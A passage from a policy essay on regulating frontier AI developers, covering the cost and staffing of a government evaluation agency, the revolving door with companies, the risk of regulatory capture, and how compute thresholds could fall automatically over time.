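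Money could solve part of this. An agency with 150 specialists at $400,000 each would cost $60 million a year in salaries, or $12 million for each of five large developers. That is about 3% of what the checkpoint in the worked example costs one developer. The agency also needs less expertise than the companies do, since checking a reading is easier than building a model. This is certainly true of a count of chip hours, but less true of judging whether a model could replace a company's researchers. METR and Anthropic were both uncertain about that after weeks of work with the best evidence available.

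For now, agencies rely on outside groups for expertise. METR gives technical help to the European AI Office and works with the UK's AI Security Institute, but it depends on AI companies for access to their models. People also move between agencies and companies. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' risk summaries. Nothing suggests that any of them acted improperly, and such moves are one of the few ways for an agency to learn how the companies work. Banning agency staff from joining a developer for two years after they leave would reduce the temptation to be lenient, but it would also deter some of the best applicants.

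An agency can also be captured, as Stigler would have predicted. A developer has as much to gain from escaping a threshold set by an agency as from escaping one set by anyone else. In the worked example, it would pay up to $95 million, more than the agency's entire payroll, for a one in four chance of escaping. Having one body set the threshold and another measure the model doesn't prevent this, because a favour from either is enough. It would work better to have two bodies measure the model separately and to apply the checkpoint if either finds that the model has crossed the threshold. If the developer had an independent one in four chance of swaying each body, it would have about a 6% chance of swaying both, and would pay no more than $24 million to try. But false alarms would be more common.

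The hardest objection to answer may be that agencies are slow. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by two-thirds a year, a computing threshold that an agency takes 18 months to change will be about five times too high by then. Legislators could write the decline into the law, so that the threshold fell every year unless the agency gave public reasons for stopping it. Delay would then tighten the rule instead of loosening it, so developers, who usually benefit from a slow agency, would want a quick one. But a threshold that fell too fast would soon cover small companies far behind the frontier.

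According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to publish ideas by 15 December on how governments could support evaluators of this kind, including who should pay them, what they should see and how they can stay independent. This will be a developer's plan for its own supervision, so it matters whether the company would still choose its evaluators and decide what they may publish, and whether their objections would require anything to stop.
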